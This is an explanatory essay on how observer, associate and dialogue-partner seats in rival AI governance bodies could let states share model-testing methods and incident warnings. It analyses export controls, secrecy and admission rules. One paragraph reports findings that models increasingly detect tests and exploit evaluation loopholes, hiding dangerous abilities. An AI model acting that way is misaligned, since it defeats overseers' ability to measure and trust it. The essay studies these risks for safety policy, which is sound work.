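# What partial membership in rival AI governance bodies can achieve for safety

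## The rival AI bodies and the grades of membership

Governments have begun to join separate international bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, counts China, Russia and a few dozen mostly developing countries as members. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) connects government bodies that work on how to test advanced AI models. Most of its ten members are allies of the United States. Only Kenya belongs to both organizations. Each membership forms the core of a bloc, meaning a group of states that cooperate on AI mainly with one another and treat another group as rivals.

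India's government stayed out of WAICO, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*, and the US standards agency NIST does not list India among the Network's members in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Indian officials might still want to know how the Network's members test whether a model can help a novice break into a power company's computers. Or they might want details of a Chinese model's serious failure in an Indonesian hospital because Indian hospitals run the same model. India could apply for full membership, but politically it would seem to be picking a side. It could also ask a friendly member for copies of the documents, or the body could offer it a seat without a vote.

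Such a seat is a form of partial membership, meaning any formal status in an organization short of full voting membership. Its appeal is clear, since the outsider can attend meetings while the members keep control of the decisions. It is much less clear whether the outsider then receives test methods and warnings.

### Test methods and incident warnings

An evaluation method is a procedure for measuring what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) can find security holes in software. The institute's staff collect programs with known holes, decide which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets, run it, and count the holes it finds. Each of those choices affects the score. A model may fail on its first attempt but succeed on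 its fiftieth, or look harmless without tools but do much better with a few standard ones. A score from another country's institute is therefore of little use without the test settings, which a second institute needs to repeat the test or dispute the result.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. To test these safeguards, testers try many jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get the model to comply anyway, and record how often they succeed. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, writes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero describes how Chinese developers release their models with open weights, so that anyone can download,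 run and alter them. Together, these observations give blocs a good reason to share testing methods, because weak safeguards affect everyone who runs a copy of the model, wherever they live.

Incident information describes what happened when an AI system caused harm or nearly did, why it happened, and what fixed it. For example, a hospital assistant that sorts referral letters by urgency might start to overlook the word "urgent" in scanned letters after an update, and a nurse might notice before any patient is harmed. A useful warning would include the model and version, the cause of the error, and the correction, so that another hospital could check its own system the same afternoon. Without the cause, the warning would be hardly more useful than a newspaper story. Yet the cause is also what a developer or a government has most reason to withhold, because it may embarrass the developer or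 help an attacker.

### WAICO

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual industry and diplomatic gathering in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents the proposal as part of an effort towards open, inclusive and equitable AI development. Li unveiled it together with a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026). The idea dates back to China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, describes the connection in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The article identifies two principles of the 2023 initiative as WAICO's groundwork: respect for national sovereignty in how states deploy AI, and the treatment of AI as a global public good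 under the United Nations (UN).

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), the official statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes both cooperation on AI and its global governance. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's report from the conference the next day, reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, called it an answer to "the call of the Global South".

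Eight more states followed within weeks. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and SESEC adds Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia. That made 37 members by August, with 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). By November there were 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share seems high, since ordinary population figures for these states add up to about two-fifths of humanity.

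The states absent from WAICO matter more for partial membership than the number that have joined. No Western or strongly Western-aligned state is among the founders, and India's World, a foreign-policy magazine, reports that none is likely to join. SESEC notes that WAICO describes itself as open to any state, so these states are not shut out. A government that could join but won't for political reasons is a natural candidate for a lesser status, provided that status is less politically damaging.

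WAICO has two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. Under the observer clause, as SESEC summarises it, the Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organization. The clause has no test of region, alliance or level of development, so the United States is as eligible as India, and organizations such as the European Union might also qualify. It does not mention companies, universities or laboratories. This is a gap because the first people to learn of an AI incident usually work for the developer or for the customer using the system.

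SESEC's summary covers who may become an observer and who decides. It lists no right to speak, receive documents or attend working groups, and it gives no term for the status or grounds on which the Council could withdraw it. Access to the working groups probably matters most for safety, because councils of intergovernmental organizations mostly deal with budgets, programmes and appointments. If WAICO's members ever compare test methods, they will do it in a technical group, and an observer who may attend only Council meetings will miss it. Unless the agreement fixes these rights elsewhere, they will depend on rules of procedure that the Council writes for itself, which could be generous or restrictive.

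The Council may not have had occasion to write any such rules yet, and the observer clause is probably still unused. States that sign such an agreement normally still have to approve it at home, and approvals began only in the autumn. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports, among the day's other votes, that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first country to do so, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, and its foreign ministry must now notify the Chinese government, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). After the signing ceremony, SESEC described the leadership and governance as still unfinished.

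Then there is the matter of what an observer would observe. SESEC gives WAICO three work priorities:

- Capacity building comes first: policy exchanges, technological cooperation, training and joint research, so that developing countries get access to AI and benefit from it.
- WAICO is also to match supply with demand, by bringing together states that want AI applications with those that can provide them, and by supporting open-source projects.
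- In UN affairs, it is to help put into practice the Global Digital Compact (a set of commitments on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024) and the Sustainable Development Goals.

This list includes neither the testing of frontier models nor the reporting of incidents. The closest thing to either is the harmonization of technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an intergovernmental body for communications in the post-Soviet region, lists it as one of WAICO's main functions, along with interoperability and open source. Such standards can specify how to test a model, but they can also specify a file format. The aims also include safe and trustworthy AI, but the concrete offers so far are in other areas. They include 5,000 specialized training places for developing countries, which CISS's *From Shanghai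 to the World* (2026) lists among the results of the July conference. Blablová also reports cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system for weather warnings.

Outside experts disagree about WAICO's significance. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, treats WAICO as a parallel institution through which China can normalize its own approach to AI governance. It can do this without replacing any existing forum. It can train officials, convene governments and set technical standards, and members can then carry the habits they learn into more influential forums. Caster faults Serbia for lending the organization early legitimacy. Blablová thinks it may be wrong to start by viewing WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body, and calls it "an institutionalized container for AI-related activities already happening bilaterally". Blablová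 adds that little is known about how it will function or who will fund it.

Both were writing within three weeks of the signing, so they had little evidence. The priorities and the first offers fit Blablová's account better. But Caster's worry applies directly to observers, because a Western government that accepts a seat in Shanghai lends WAICO some standing without gaining a vote on what it does. The seat is therefore worth taking only if it brings something useful. Blablová thinks it might, because if WAICO pushed for more rigorous testing of Chinese and other widely used models, it could make AI safer well beyond its members.

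Another difficulty is that China's own testers work outside WAICO, which is a new organization with its own Secretariat and 38 governments to serve. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, explains that a growing number of Chinese institutions do the kind of safety work that government AI safety institutes do in other countries. An American or British observer at WAICO's Council would sit with diplomats, and might be no closer to the researchers who know how Chinese laboratories test a model.

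### The Network

The Network grew out of national institutes that several governments created to study and test advanced AI. In the Seoul Statement of May 2024, a group of governments committed to linking these institutes, and the US Commerce Department held the first meeting in San Francisco that November. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The body was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

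The network took its present name in December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator at the same time. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the new name as reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety" and includes "measurement" and "evaluation". It is hard to tell from the name change how much the work itself changed, since members had exchanged knowledge about evaluation from the start.

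The Network is a technical body without regulatory power, so it cannot order a company to test a model or keep one off the market. Its members compare measurement methods and try to agree on good practice. In February 2026 they published a list of points of agreement and open questions on automated evaluations, in which software runs the tests. The Network is the more interesting of the two bodies for a state that wants test methods.

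The Network is also the only one of these bodies without a documented form of partial membership. Neither the UK government nor NIST mentions an observer or associate class when describing it, or explains how an eleventh member would join. The only special role they mention is Coordinator, which a full member holds.

Outsiders have already taken part in some meetings. China was not a member at the San Francisco meeting, but DigiChina reports that individual experts from Chinese institutions joined some of the sessions. In San Diego, representatives of industry and other technical organizations took part in the exchanges on automated evaluation. An informal body can invite guests without needing a rule, but those guests have no claim to another invitation. Formal observers would expect to be invited, and a host who wanted to drop one would at least have to do so openly.

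Two leading members also describe the Network's purpose in ways that would support different decisions on observers. NIST states that the American body in the Network, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The last aim is hard to reconcile with a standing seat for China, though not with one for India. Adam Beaumont, interim director of Britain's AI Security Institute, argued in the UK government announcement that developers build and deploy advanced AI globally, "so our approach to evaluating them has to be global too". He may have meant only the existing partners, but a government that wanted to open the Network a little could cite his argument.

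WAICO has a written provision for observers but, so far, little safety testing for them to see, while the Network has the testing but no written provision for observers. If the blocs exchanged seats now, the WAICO side would therefore gain much more than the Network side.

### The wider forums

Two other institutions are relevant alternatives. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, hosts the Global Partnership on AI, where governments work on putting the OECD's AI principles into practice. SESEC calls WAICO its counterpart for developing countries.

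The UN has the widest reach. Its General Assembly voted on 26 August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess the risks, opportunities and impacts of AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The panel was to present its annual reports at the Dialogue's meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (潘, 2025), a Xinhua report on the vote. At WAICO's launch the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", and every nation can have one in the UN's own Dialogue, which solves the problem of admission. But the panel's annual assessment is not a test procedure that an institute can run, and it is far too slow to serve as a warning.

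### Observers, associates and dialogue partners

Partial membership comes in three common grades. Organizations use the labels loosely, so an observer in one may have more access than an associate in another. The rights that come with a label depend on each body's rules.

An observer is a state admitted to an organization's meetings without a vote, usually with limited rights to speak and to receive documents. Many organizations give the same status to other organizations. For example, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency for patents and copyright, considers applicants at its yearly assemblies. *接纳观察员* (2026), a WIPO paper on the admission of observers, lists the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among the applicants. Those admitted may attend the assemblies, and WIPO also invites them to committees and working groups whose subject appears to concern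 them directly. A similar provision at WAICO would make an observer's seat much more useful to a safety institute, because it would give the institute access to the meetings where specialists work.

An associate has some of a member's rights and duties, often within a single programme or committee. Norway, for example, is outside the European Union but takes part in its research programme, Horizon Europe, as an associated country. Norway pays into the budget, and its universities compete for grants much as those of member states do, but only member states vote on the law behind the programme. An associate of the Network might join one series of joint tests, contribute staff and computing time, and see the results of that series only. Associates therefore do some of the work, which observers usually do not. This could be a considerable advantage for evaluation methods, because people learn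 much of how to run a test well by running it.

A dialogue partner is further removed from an organization, which invites it to regular talks but keeps it out of internal work. The United States has this status with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose foreign ministers meet the American secretary of state most years and hold their own meetings separately. The two sides can use such talks to warn each other about an incident if both are willing. The talks are poorly suited to sharing a test method, which takes specialists, documents and many follow-up questions.

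The phrase "dialogue partner" has already appeared in AI diplomacy on the Chinese side. In a text on AI cooperation, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, members of this security and economic grouping, which includes China and Russia, undertake to "develop a dialogue partner mechanism in the field of AI" and to coordinate governance rules and technical standards more closely. The mechanism could mean a formal status for outside states, which the grouping already grants in its general work, or only regular talks among member governments. India, which stayed out of WAICO, is a full member of the grouping.

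## What states could share, and when sharing with a partial member pays

An observer's or associate's seat is worth roughly as much as the information that comes with it, and members will hand some kinds of information to a rival far more readily than others. Eight kinds matter for testing models and responding to incidents. From the least sensitive to the most, they are:

| Kind of information | What a rival gains in safety | What it could misuse |
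|---|---|---|
| Published good practice | A starting point for a new testing institute | Almost nothing, since anyone can read it |
| Test protocols and statistics | Scores that two institutes can compare, with honest margins of error | Little, though a developer could tune a model to the test settings |
| Evaluation software | Working tools, and a way to repeat another institute's test exactly | Some reuse in ordinary model development |
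| Incident notices | Time to check its own systems for the same fault | Propaganda, and a hint about systems that nobody has fixed yet |
| Results on a named model | A warning about a model that its own hospitals or banks may run | A guide to the model's weak points and to its developer's progress |
| Unpublished test questions | A test that its developers have not trained their models on | Training on the questions to get a clean score |
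| Techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | Tests that do not underrate dangerous abilities | Better performance from its own models, almost at once |
| Forensic detail on an incident | The exact cause, so that it can look for the same cause at home | Working attack methods, trade secrets and knowledge of the victim's defences |

The order is a judgement, and a document's subject can matter more than its type. A full forensic file on a hospital assistant that misread scanned letters would do little harm in a rival's hands. A protocol for testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent might do a lot of harm, because it may list the steps where amateurs usually get stuck.

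The case for sharing results on a named model also depends on whose model it is. If Britain's AI Security Institute found a weakness in a Chinese open-weight model, its staff could tell officials in Beijing with little harm to Britain, since the model is already public. Sharing the same finding about an unreleased American model would give China information about a competitor's best work.

### Where rivals could cooperate

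Twenty-two researchers, most of them at British and North American universities and think tanks, have looked at the problem by field of research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of working with a rival:

- The work might advance what the best models anywhere can do.
- It might help the rival more than one's own side.
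- It might expose secrets about something else, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
- A hostile partner might use it to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared code.

Bucknall and colleagues weigh these risks and judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practice, and infrastructure means shared tools and computers. A protocol mostly records what everyone involved already knows, so neither side reveals much. Verification can be limited to confirming a claim that both sides have already heard, although an inspector in a data centre will see the security systems as well as the chips.

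Evaluations are riskier to share, largely because of elicitation, the techniques that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. The clearest example is the instruction to "think step by step", which made language models much better at many tasks. Testers needed it because a test without it could underrate a model, but developers wanted it too, and later built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. An institute that shares such a technique with a rival's testers is in effect sharing it with the rival's developers. Sharing a test with a numerical score carries a related risk, because a team trying to make its model better at hacking can use the score to track its progress.

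"Evaluations" is a broad category, though, and much of it is harmless. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in general testing software such as Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, or Project Moonshot, from Singapore. They are also not very worried about joint work on whether models produce false or biased content. They tell governments to expect more trouble in the harder areas, but not to avoid them.

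The comparison covers risks but leaves the benefits to later research, which limits its use to anyone deciding whether to offer a rival a seat. Verification is relatively low-risk, but it would mainly help an institute decide whether to believe a rival's results, and it provides no test method or warning. Protocols seem a better place to start because they are fairly safe to share and an institute can use them immediately.

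Bucknall and colleagues also count standards for incident reporting among the protocols. They suggest that states agree on what an AI incident is, which incidents are serious enough to report, and who should receive which details. The existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents the press didn't cover. Two rival states could agree on a reporting form without exchanging any reports, and their officials would then know what to send if one state later needed to warn the other quickly.

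Unpublished test questions are harder to share, because they lose their value once a developer trains on them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Leaked questions would probably make this worse by showing models what tests look like.

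An institute can get around some of this by letting others use its test without giving them a copy. Bucknall and colleagues point to early work on secure environments in which testers can evaluate a model while keeping the test data private. A Chinese developer could then put its model through a British test without seeing the questions, provided it trusted the environment with the model. An associate might find this access more useful than documents.

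### What export rules allow

Governments also restrict technology exports, and the restrictions can cover knowledge as well as goods. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They are among 40 technologies that the ministry's draft would add to China's export catalogue. The draft would ban 14 of these from export and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

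The proposed controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, or access to a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster distinguished using a Chinese model as an online service from transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad. A British institute could therefore keep testing Chinese models over the internet, or download one that is already public, without anyone in China exporting controlled technology.

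The controls could restrict the sharing of unpublished detail. Suppose a Chinese laboratory worked out why one of its agents had written malicious software during a test and then modified it. A foreign testing institute would very much want the explanation, but whether the laboratory could send it would depend on whether the final list covered it. AsiaOne reports that the ministry gave the misuse of such agents as one reason for the controls. Public comments closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the proposal.

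American law draws a similar line. The Export Administration Regulations have long excluded technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. Unpublished technical detail about a controlled item may need a licence, and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States usually counts as an export too. Disclosing such detail aloud at a meeting in San Francisco could therefore break the law, even if the listener had observer status. The regulations' controls on intrusion software already exempt technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. A similar exemption for AI incidents would remove one excuse for not sharing warnings about them.

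In both countries, then, publishing something is often easier than sharing it privately with a rival. An institute whose lawyers worry about handing a harmless protocol to an observer can put the protocol on its website instead, but then the observer no longer needs the seat to get it.

### Why members hold back

Even where the law allows sharing, a state may withhold information that would reveal how it was obtained. A satellite photograph that proves another country is building a secret reactor also shows how sharp the satellite's camera is. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that fear of exposing sources and methods often stops states from revealing other states' violations of international rules. They think this problem calls for secrecy, whereas scholars had long argued that international organizations solve information problems by increasing transparency. An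 organization can encourage states to share sensitive material if its staff can analyse it and act on it without circulating it widely.

Carnegie and Carson studied the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Using new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that states shared more intelligence once the agency became better at protecting it. The number of undeclared nuclear facilities also fell. The increase in sharing is the more persuasive result because it follows directly from their argument. Many other things affect whether a government builds a secret facility, so it is harder to tell how much of that decline came from better protection of intelligence.

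States that supply secret intelligence to an organization gain some leverage over it, and other members may resent decisions based on files they cannot read. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for the agencies that provide it and the organizations that receive it, but still considers such sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements.

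Forensic detail on an AI incident poses much the same problem as the photograph. A log of how an intruder misused a model also reveals what the developer's monitoring can detect and, by omission, what it misses. However, the IAEA protects secrets by keeping them from other member states, whereas observer status would bring a rival's officials closer to them. The nuclear evidence therefore supports giving the full file to a small, trusted staff that sends out a short notice with the cause and the fix, but offers little support for admitting more states to the meetings where members discuss the file.

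WAICO's Secretariat might eventually do such work, but an American laboratory is unlikely to trust it with forensic files any time soon. If members don't trust the staff either, they will send less once a rival can read what they send.

### What a silent reader costs

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Ten members share 20 incident reports a year, and each report is worth 1 to every state that reads it, including the one that wrote it. The total value is 20 × 10 = 200. The members then admit a rival as an observer. Because they are nervous about the rival, they withhold 10% of their reports, so 18 remain for 11 readers. What happens next depends on how many reports the rival files itself:

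| Situation | Reports each state reads | Value to the original ten | Value to the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 20 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Rival files nothing | 18 | 180 | 18 | 198 |
| Rival files one report | 19 | 190 | 19 | 209 |
| Rival files two reports | 20 | 200 | 20 | 220 |

If the rival files nothing, its gain of 18 does not make up for the members' loss of 20. One report from the rival raises the total above 200, but the original members are still worse off than before. They avoid a loss only if the rival files two reports.

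If members withhold a share w of their R reports, the rival has to file wR reports of average value to make up the members' loss, however many members there are. If the rival files nothing, the total value to all readers, including the rival, still rises as long as w is below 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of members. That limit is about 9% for a body of ten, like the Network, but only about 2.6% for one of 38, like WAICO. In a large body, a little extra caution by every member can therefore outweigh the benefit to one new reader.

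Some reports are worth more than others, and members will withhold the most revealing ones first. Suppose the two missing reports were worth 5 each and the other 18 were worth 1 each. Each member would lose 10 of its original 28, and the rival would have to contribute reports worth 10 to make up for it. If a rule only counted reports, the rival could satisfy it with two minor ones, such as reports of chatbots giving the wrong opening hours, and the members would be much worse off.

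There are two ways in which a silent observer might still be worth having:

- Members could keep circulating the two sensitive reports among themselves. The ten would then lose nothing, the rival would read 18, and the total would rise to 218. This is the best case for partial membership as a separate grade, since it lets members show a rival some of their information without keeping the rest from one another. It works only if members trust the inner circle enough to go on using it.

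- The rival's safety might also benefit everyone else. If each report that the rival read made every original member safer by one-ninth of a point, the members would recover the 20 points they had lost. That seems plausible for a fault in an open-weight model that companies run all over the world. It is much less plausible for a fault in a system that only one country uses, and any misuse by the rival would count against it.

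Without either of these, members need an associate to have some duty to contribute in return for access, as associates often do. This duty is easier to enforce for test methods than for incident reports, because other members can see whether an associate has sent the two engineers and the computing time it promised for a joint test. If a state files no incident reports, they cannot easily tell whether it had no incidents that year or didn't disclose them.

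### Entry conditions and staged admission

A duty to contribute also helps members to judge who is asking to join. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that states design international institutions deliberately to suit their own goals. From this they derive a set of conjectures, which they offer as propositions for other researchers to test. Three concern membership:

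- States restrict membership more when each has a stronger incentive to cheat.
- They also restrict it more when they are less sure what the others want.
- They widen it when the main quarrel is over who gains most.

The conjecture about cheating suggests treating test methods and incident reports differently. Koremenos and colleagues use technical standards as an example of a subject on which nobody gains by defecting and everyone benefits when more states take part. A common way to report test scores is a standard of this kind, so a body could let many states help develop it. Each state would like to read the others' incident reports without filing its own, so the conjecture favours a smaller group or stricter conditions for sharing them. The same organization could sensibly admit India to its standards committee and keep it off the incident mailing list.

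When members are unsure of an applicant's intentions, a demanding entry condition can help them judge. A state that means to cooperate will accept the condition, while one that only wants to benefit from others' efforts may find it too demanding. Koremenos and colleagues point to the World Trade Organization, which requires applicants to bring key economic rules into line with its own. They warn that "when the price of membership is too low, membership is not informative". Observer status usually requires little of a government, so members learn little about whether it plans to help from a request for that status, and more from an offer to contribute staff and computing time.

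Their conjecture about disputes over gains favours wider membership. When only two rivals cooperate, each may worry about any advantage the other gains. With more states involved, one rival's advantage matters less to each of the others. American officials might therefore tolerate a Chinese presence in a forum of 40 governments sooner than in a small working group. But a forum that large is a poor place to discuss the settings of a cyber test. Exclusion is also risky because, as Koremenos and colleagues note, states left outside may evade or undermine the rules.

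Members don't have to settle all this at once. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that a group of states can reach deeper cooperation if the most willing begin alone and admit others gradually, according to how much those states want to cooperate. Newcomers then join under rules that the first members have already set. If everyone joins at the start, the least willing help to write the rules and can weaken them.

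WAICO started with 29 signatories, which may be one reason its aims are so broad. The Network began with ten willing governments, so it is closer to what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend. Their argument works less well for a rival bloc because it depends on latecomers wanting to join badly enough to accept rules they did not write, and China has its own organization. The Chinese government could reasonably refuse to treat the Network's methods as settled and itself as an applicant.

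Partial membership makes it easier to add duties and share documents one step at a time. A testing body might begin by discussing protocols with an associate, then run a joint test on something fairly harmless, such as whether models invent legal cases. If that went well, they could begin exchanging incident notices. A rival keeps what it has learned even if members later withdraw its invitation, so at each stage they should share only information whose misuse they could tolerate. They would share elicitation techniques and forensic files very late, if at all.

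Staging also requires someone to track who contributes. Koremenos and colleagues describe a model in which a central authority can expel members who do too little, and close monitoring encourages everyone to contribute because shirkers expect to be caught. A one-year seat that members renew only if the associate has done its share of the testing would apply the same idea and cause less public conflict than an expulsion.

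### What a state could have learned anyway

All of these calculations can overstate the benefit of a seat, because rivals already read much of each other's safety work. Bengio and colleagues wrote their report with advice from a panel that included nominees from China and India, and anyone can read it. The Network publishes some of its methods, and Inspect is free to download. If an Indian observer at a Network meeting received only a protocol that was already public, the seat would save India a little searching at most.

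In the invented example, suppose that 12 of the 20 reports would have become public anyway. The rival could already read those 12 before admission, so the starting total was 212 instead of 200. Admission brings the rival six more reports, while the members lose 20 points because of their own caution. The total falls to 198, a loss of 14 instead of the 2 in the first calculation.

We can credit a seat with a transfer of information only if we know when the state received the information, when it became public, and what the private version added. Getting a test protocol two months early rarely matters much, but getting an incident notice that early could help a hospital avoid the same failure. Help with running a test is also a benefit of the seat, even if the written method is public, because a short call with the people who designed the test can save weeks of work.

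A state may also have another private source. AsiaOne reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September 2026, so a warning that reached Beijing through that channel would not depend on a seat in either organization. But public sources are the most common alternative and the easiest to check. The test for any case of partial membership is therefore whether public sources would have given the state the same information soon enough and in enough detail to use it.

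## What the rules allow observers, associates and dialogue partners to do

If the Network offered India a seat without a vote, officials in New Delhi would want to know before accepting whether their delegate could read a draft test protocol, comment on it and suggest a different one. They couldn't tell from the word "observer", and the AI bodies are too new to have much practice to go by. Older organizations have had decades to write down what their partial members may do.

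Five international institutions are useful comparisons. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was the trade treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced in 1995. The WTO's *Institutions and Procedure*, a chapter of the official guide to GATT, collects the GATT rules on observers. The Arctic Council brings together the eight states with Arctic territory, including Russia and the United States, and its ministers revised its rules of procedure in Kiruna, Sweden, in 2013 (Arctic Council, 2013). The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), whose members include China, Russia and India, has admitted outside states as observers and dialogue partners. The OECD admits outsiders to single committees and projects. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, lets each member choose how closely to follow each technical committee.

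| Status | Attend | Receive documents | Speak | Propose | Vote | Lose the seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT observer, from 1993 | Most meetings, but not the Budget Committee | Main document series | After members | Cannot add items to a session's agenda | No | After five years without membership talks, unless the Council extends the status |
| Arctic Council observer | Meetings and working groups, unless senior officials decide otherwise | No general right | In working groups, after members, if the chair agrees | Projects only, through an Arctic state or an indigenous organization | No | For breaking the rules, or once ministers no longer agree on the seat |
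| SCO dialogue partner | Meetings in the fields that its memorandum names | Depends on the memorandum | Depends on the memorandum | Depends on the memorandum | No | A matter for the heads of state, who grant the status |
| OECD associate | As a member, within one body | As a member | As a member | As a member | Joins in that body's decisions | If the OECD ends the partnership |
| ISO observing member | Committee meetings | Committee documents | Yes, and it may send written comments | May propose a new standard | Not in the committee, but usually on the late drafts | Chooses its own status |

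From left to right, the columns roughly follow the order in which organizations grant rights to partial members. Organizations first let partial members attend meetings, and usually let them speak after full members have finished. They are much slower to let partial members make proposals, and slowest to let them take part in decisions. The OECD and ISO depart from this order because they grant rights committee by committee.

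### The price of admission

In May 1990 the GATT Council, which handled most business between the annual sessions, discussed the Soviet Union's request to become an observer. Under the loose rules of the time, observers could attend and join in the discussion but not vote, and in practice they spoke after the members. The Council agreed to review observers' rights and obligations. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the consultations ended in a formal decision in July 1993.

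Under that decision, a government that wanted to observe the Council had to declare that it meant to start negotiating for full membership within five years. It also had to describe its economic and trade policies and any reforms it planned. Any full party could later ask to give the Council new information of this kind. If five years passed without negotiations, the observer had to explain why and ask for an extension. Observers also had to help pay for the service, and from 1994 GATT asked each for half of the smallest contribution from a full party.

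The WTO has kept GATT's five-year expectation. Turkmenistan became a WTO observer in July 2020 on the understanding that it would apply for membership within five years (WTO 2020). That brought the number of observer governments intending to join to 24.

Observer status of this kind is a step toward membership. It would suit a government that was undecided about WAICO, but not one that had decided against joining and only wanted to follow the work on test methods. India's officials could hardly promise to open membership talks by 2031 just to learn what the working groups were doing, and a rival bloc would find that promise even harder to make.

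The Arctic Council can't use the same condition, because a country like India can't become an Arctic state by negotiating. India and China both became observers at the Kiruna meeting that adopted the revised rules, and they can stay observers indefinitely. Ministers instead consider whether an applicant recognizes the Arctic states' sovereignty and jurisdiction in the region, respects the interests and culture of the indigenous peoples there, and has relevant expertise and money to contribute. Every four years, observers that want to keep their status should confirm this and submit an account of what they have contributed.

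This comes closer to what the AI bodies would need. A testing network could ask an outside state to accept a few principles, such as disclosing the settings behind any score it reports, and to lend some staff, without asking it to change sides. Copying the sovereignty criterion would be riskier. India can easily accept Norway's jurisdiction over Norwegian waters, but an AI version of the criterion could just as easily require applicants to endorse one bloc's view of how states should govern AI. Taking the seat would then look like a political choice again.

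The SCO had two grades below membership until recently. When Laos signed its memorandum as a dialogue partner in July 2026, there were ten members, two observers (Afghanistan and Mongolia) and 15 dialogue partners, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's *老挝正式成为上合组织对话伙伴* (2026). A state could seek to move up a grade, and Azerbaijan, a dialogue partner, had applied to become an observer, according to Report's *SCO countries decide to create single status of 'SCO Partner'* (2025). But on 1 September 2025 the members announced in Tianjin that they would merge the two grades into a single status, "SCO partner", which would remove the step Azerbaijan had applied to take.

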